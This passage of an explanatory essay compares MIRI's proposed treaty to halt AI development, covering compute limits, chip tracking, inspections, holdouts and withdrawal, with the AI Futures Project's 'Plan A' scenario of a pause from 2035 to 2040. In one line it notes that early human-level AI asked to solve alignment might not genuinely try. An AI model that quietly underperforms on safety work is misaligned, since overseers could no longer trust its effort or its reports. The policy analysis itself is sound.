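| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with some exemptions | Over two years |
| Over 10²³, to improve a model older than the treaty | Banned | Over ten weeks |

Some developers were already exceeding the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about three times the limit. By the middle of that year, 50 to 100 models were above it, and anyone could download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but stop anyone from improving them much. Companies could still run services such as ChatGPT with their existing models, and developers of self-driving cars or medical systems could apply for exemptions.

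Limits on training would not be enough, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in about four years, and someone with 16 chips could train it in a week. A later MIRI post suggested that the computing needed to match an existing model might be falling 60-fold a year, which would shorten those four years to about 14 months.

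The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

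### Finding the chips and checking their use

Members would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with 10,000 or more H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 H100s could be quite difficult.

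New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

They would then have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. They could measure its power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's claims. They could also require slow cables between the chips. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model.

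Secure devices on the chips could eventually replace most of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect the devices to take two to five years to develop. Where inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to power the chips off, which could turn a development halt into a partial shutdown. In the first months there would be few trained inspectors and no reliable devices, so many data centres might have to close. Their customers would want them reopened before anyone knew whether the agreement worked.

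Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of its germ weapons at the Security Council. A refusal would alarm the other government, which would then have to decide how to respond by relying on its own spies and satellites instead of an inspection.

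### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every country to join.

In November 2025 MIRI replied to the objection that holdouts would make the agreement pointless. Members would refuse to sell holdouts AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and the chips holdouts already had would wear out or become obsolete. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, anyone else would find it virtually impossible to produce modern AI chips. Countries that joined could own chips under supervision and use the coalition's computers for approved work, and poorer members would get technical help.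 Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government taking such action would have to state publicly its targets and when it would stop, and it could not use the action to take territory. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

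These threats might work against a small country that depends on trade with the coalition. They would be much less believable against the United States or China, since bombing a data centre in either would risk nuclear war. Even a small country may hold out, as North Korea did when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without ever signing the treaty. It has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But Scher and colleagues think a single unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone, so by their standard an AI treaty that worked equally well would have failed.

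MIRI concedes several other weaknesses, including that researchers could move to a foreign project. So few people can advance the best AI that even a few of them would help such a project a great deal. Members would make it illegal to help such a project from anywhere in the world and would pay former AI researchers to do safer work. This should keep most researchers at home, though a government that badly wanted superintelligence could offer them more money and protection from arrest.

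Holdouts could also keep improving their algorithms until they needed far fewer chips. MIRI thinks it would take many years for a country with little computing power to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. That is plausible if efficiency improves threefold a year, but much less so if it improves 60-fold a year. But the faster rate may depend partly on copying stronger models, and during a halt the holdouts would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

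Foreign firms with fewer safety rules could undercut the coalition's firms, which would lobby their governments to stay out. Banning imports of foreign AI services would protect the coalition's firms at home but wouldn't win back their customers in other countries. Monitoring holdouts would also be expensive, especially at first, when there would be more of them to watch and fewer members to share the cost. MIRI expects the United States and China to bear most of the early cost. In Gan's model of a two-country pause, that cost helped determine whether an agreement could start.

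### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

The treaty has no end date. A member could leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its monitored chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it.

A superpower that lost faith in the treaty, such as the United States, would more likely keep its chips and send the inspectors home than give the chips up. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as letting the American and Chinese governments install switches that could permanently disable each other's data centres. This would make leaving much less attractive, but would also require each government to trust its rival with the switch during a crisis.

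Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for ending the halt open. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have solved problems successfully for years and agreed on which methods work. They also suggest strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The conference version of the paper cites a public statement from late 2025 that would also require "strong public buy-in". People tired of the halt might consent too early, so this condition would do more to prevent an unpopular restart than a dangerous one.

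The United States and China would both have to agree to loosen or tighten the rules. If they deadlocked over loosening them, the restrictions would stay in place, as with Japan's reactors. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the training limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. If algorithms kept improving and either country refused to lower the limits permanently, people would train more and more capable models within the existing rules.

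MIRI argues that fear would make the agreement last. It compares the agreement to the alliance between the Soviet Union and the Western powers, old enemies who cooperated because Nazi Germany was a worse threat. At its peak the war cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects an AI halt to cost much less. It accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The wartime alliance held for about four years against a visible enemy, but an AI halt might have to last for decades without one.

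### Plan A: ten more years before superintelligence

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an imagined future that the group calls Plan A because it recommends this future and does not claim to predict it. In the group's account, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't act. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready.

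| Years | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to regulate AI together |
| 2030–2035 | AI keeps improving, up to the level of the best human experts |
| 2035–2040 | Development pauses while researchers work on alignment |
| 2040 | Development resumes and superintelligence arrives |

*A short summary of AI 2040* also considers a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S, and rejects it for two reasons. The first is that the pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps between governments on worse terms than today. The second is that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret.

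Like MIRI's treaty, Plan A depends on controlling chips. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of them at audited data centres called "whitesites". The plan allows one or two years to develop the necessary technology and assumes that for about ten years nobody could build up untraceable computing power. If the agreement began in 2029, that period would end in about 2039, shortly before the planned restart, leaving little room to extend the pause.

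Tracking 98.5% of chips would still leave 15,000 of every million untracked. That many H100s in one place could reach MIRI's upper training limit in less than a day. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. But intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 15,000 H100s, so a cheat would have to spread them out and train more slowly.

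Plan A would also have the two countries share information about their AI research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will cut corners. Sharing would make secret work easier to notice, but it would also help the trailing country catch up, and in Gan's model an agreement between close rivals is harder to keep.

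### The economy during Plan A, and who would restart development

Most people would hardly experience Plan A as a slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth as "roughly doubling every year". By the mid-2030s, just 8% of Americans would still work for pay. If output doubled every year, the economy would be 32 times as large after five years, and if the growth rate doubled each year from 2%, it would be nearly three times as large. Either would far exceed any growth a large country has experienced. These figures describe the slower decade as a whole, so they don't show how fast the economy would grow during the pause.

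Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." If the plan worked as described, people would get richer from existing AI and have less reason to demand a restart. But most would no longer earn a wage, so they would depend on governments or AI companies to share the wealth. Families living on state payments would care a great deal if those payments fell, even if they didn't care whether AI improved further.

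Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, calls its joint system of regulation the "linchpin". The American and Chinese governments would therefore presumably both have to approve the restart. A scenario can have both satisfied in 2040, but in reality one might decide in 2037 that its AI was safe enough while the other wanted to wait until 2045. The more confident government would then have to wait for its rival's consent or break the agreement, and by then both would have had years to prepare.

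### The main objections to Plan A

Semafor reported that some people who want AI to develop faster reject the plan because they don't believe superintelligence would be so dangerous. If they are right, even a ten-year delay would give up a great deal for no benefit.

Others accept the danger but doubt that governments would cooperate so closely. The plan needs the American and Chinese governments to agree by 2029 and keep agreeing until 2040, through at least two American presidential elections. Nobody has yet seen such political unity over AI, and Trump has refused to slow American development at all. One reader in a discussion thread on *AI 2040* thought much of the scenario was too strange to persuade a policymaker. MIRI's treaty needs even more agreement for even longer, so the doubt about cooperation applies to it at least as strongly.

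A related objection is that governments united enough to carry out Plan A could do something safer, such as dismantling the factories that make AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that without chips or factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to stop it. They still prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can monitor it. Supporters of Plan A could reply that unity might not last, and that a less costly agreement would make better use of it while it lasted.

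The hardest objection to answer is that Plan A would pause too late, once AI had matched the best human experts. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must halt development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained new ones. A thief who copied a model during Plan A's pause would start much closer to superintelligence than one who copied a 2025 model, so the other government would have less time to respond.

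The same AI could help researchers solve the alignment problem during the pause. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early human-level AI might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trying to. If they are wrong, Plan A would make much better use of five years than a halt at today's level.

### Would either plan survive a shutdown?

Both plans assume that most existing AI can safely stay on. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models at the time didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to say of 2026 models, given their programming and hacking abilities. Governments that adopted the treaty now might have to switch off some of the newest models or supervise everything they did.

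| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI that stays in use | Models older than the treaty, and approved new ones | Models up to the level of the best human experts |
| What people go without | Better general AI, perhaps for decades | Superintelligence until 2040 |
| Condition for restarting | Evidence that it would be safe | Alignment work finished by a planned date |
| Effect of a full shutdown | Members lose their main reward for joining | Most of the economy stops |

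A shutdown would make work easier for inspectors under MIRI's plan, since checking that chips are off is easier than checking what they are doing. But the plan's main reward for joining is permission to own chips and use AI. In a shutdown, the coalition would have no AI to offer, and only holdouts would be using it. Members would have to rely on threats and a shared fear of superintelligence instead. Their economies could probably manage without AI for a while, because in 2026 most people still know how to do their work without it.

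Under Plan A that would no longer be true by the mid-2030s. If AI accounted for 70% of spending and people could replace it fairly well (s = 2 in the formula used for Germany's gas), a shutdown would reduce output by about 91%. The real loss could be larger, since most people would have been out of paid work for years. Plan A is meant to let the world reverse course during the slowdown. To keep a shutdown possible, governments would have to pay people to maintain skills and older machinery that nobody needed day to day, and those payments would look wasteful until an emergency came.

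### Could a halt become permanent?

Some critics worry that a halt would be too hard to end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguished between moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering, and others that became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning. He thought a pause in AI could become a lasting ban, which would deprive the world of AI's benefits. He also expected that keeping it in place would take increasingly strict global controls.

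MIRI's treaty gives some support to this worry. It has no end date, its test for a restart depends on experts agreeing about a hard problem, and either the United States or China could block any loosening of the rules. Scher and colleagues also accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They don't think governments should monitor home computers, but a government determined to continue the halt might do so anyway.

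However, a treaty needs its members' continued consent. China could refuse to loosen the rules in 2050, but it could not easily stop the United States from leaving. The halt would therefore last only as long as the more impatient superpower was willing to wait. Smaller countries would have much less choice, because the coalition could deny them chips and threaten them with force if they left. For them, a halt that both superpowers supported could be permanent in practice.

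The superpowers could also grow used to the halt. Each would have passed laws to carry out the treaty, which would remain in force after it ended unless someone repealed them. Companies would have closed their research teams and found other ways to make money. In Japan, 21 reactors closed for good even though national governments mostly wanted restarts. But Japan was not in a race with another country. If one superpower left an AI treaty and began training again, the other would have a strong reason to repeal its own laws within weeks.

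One of Barnett's examples also suggests that a halt is more likely to last if people have a substitute for what it bans. He counted the 1958 halt in nuclear testing among those that became permanent, because the 1963 treaty later wrote part of it into law. But the original halt collapsed, and only the ban on atmospheric tests lasted, partly because countries could test underground instead. A halt on human cloning was also easier to keep because few governments badly wanted it. A halt to AI development that left people with useful AI would be the easiest kind to keep, and so the most likely to become permanent. A full shutdown would take away far more, which would give people a constant reason to end it.
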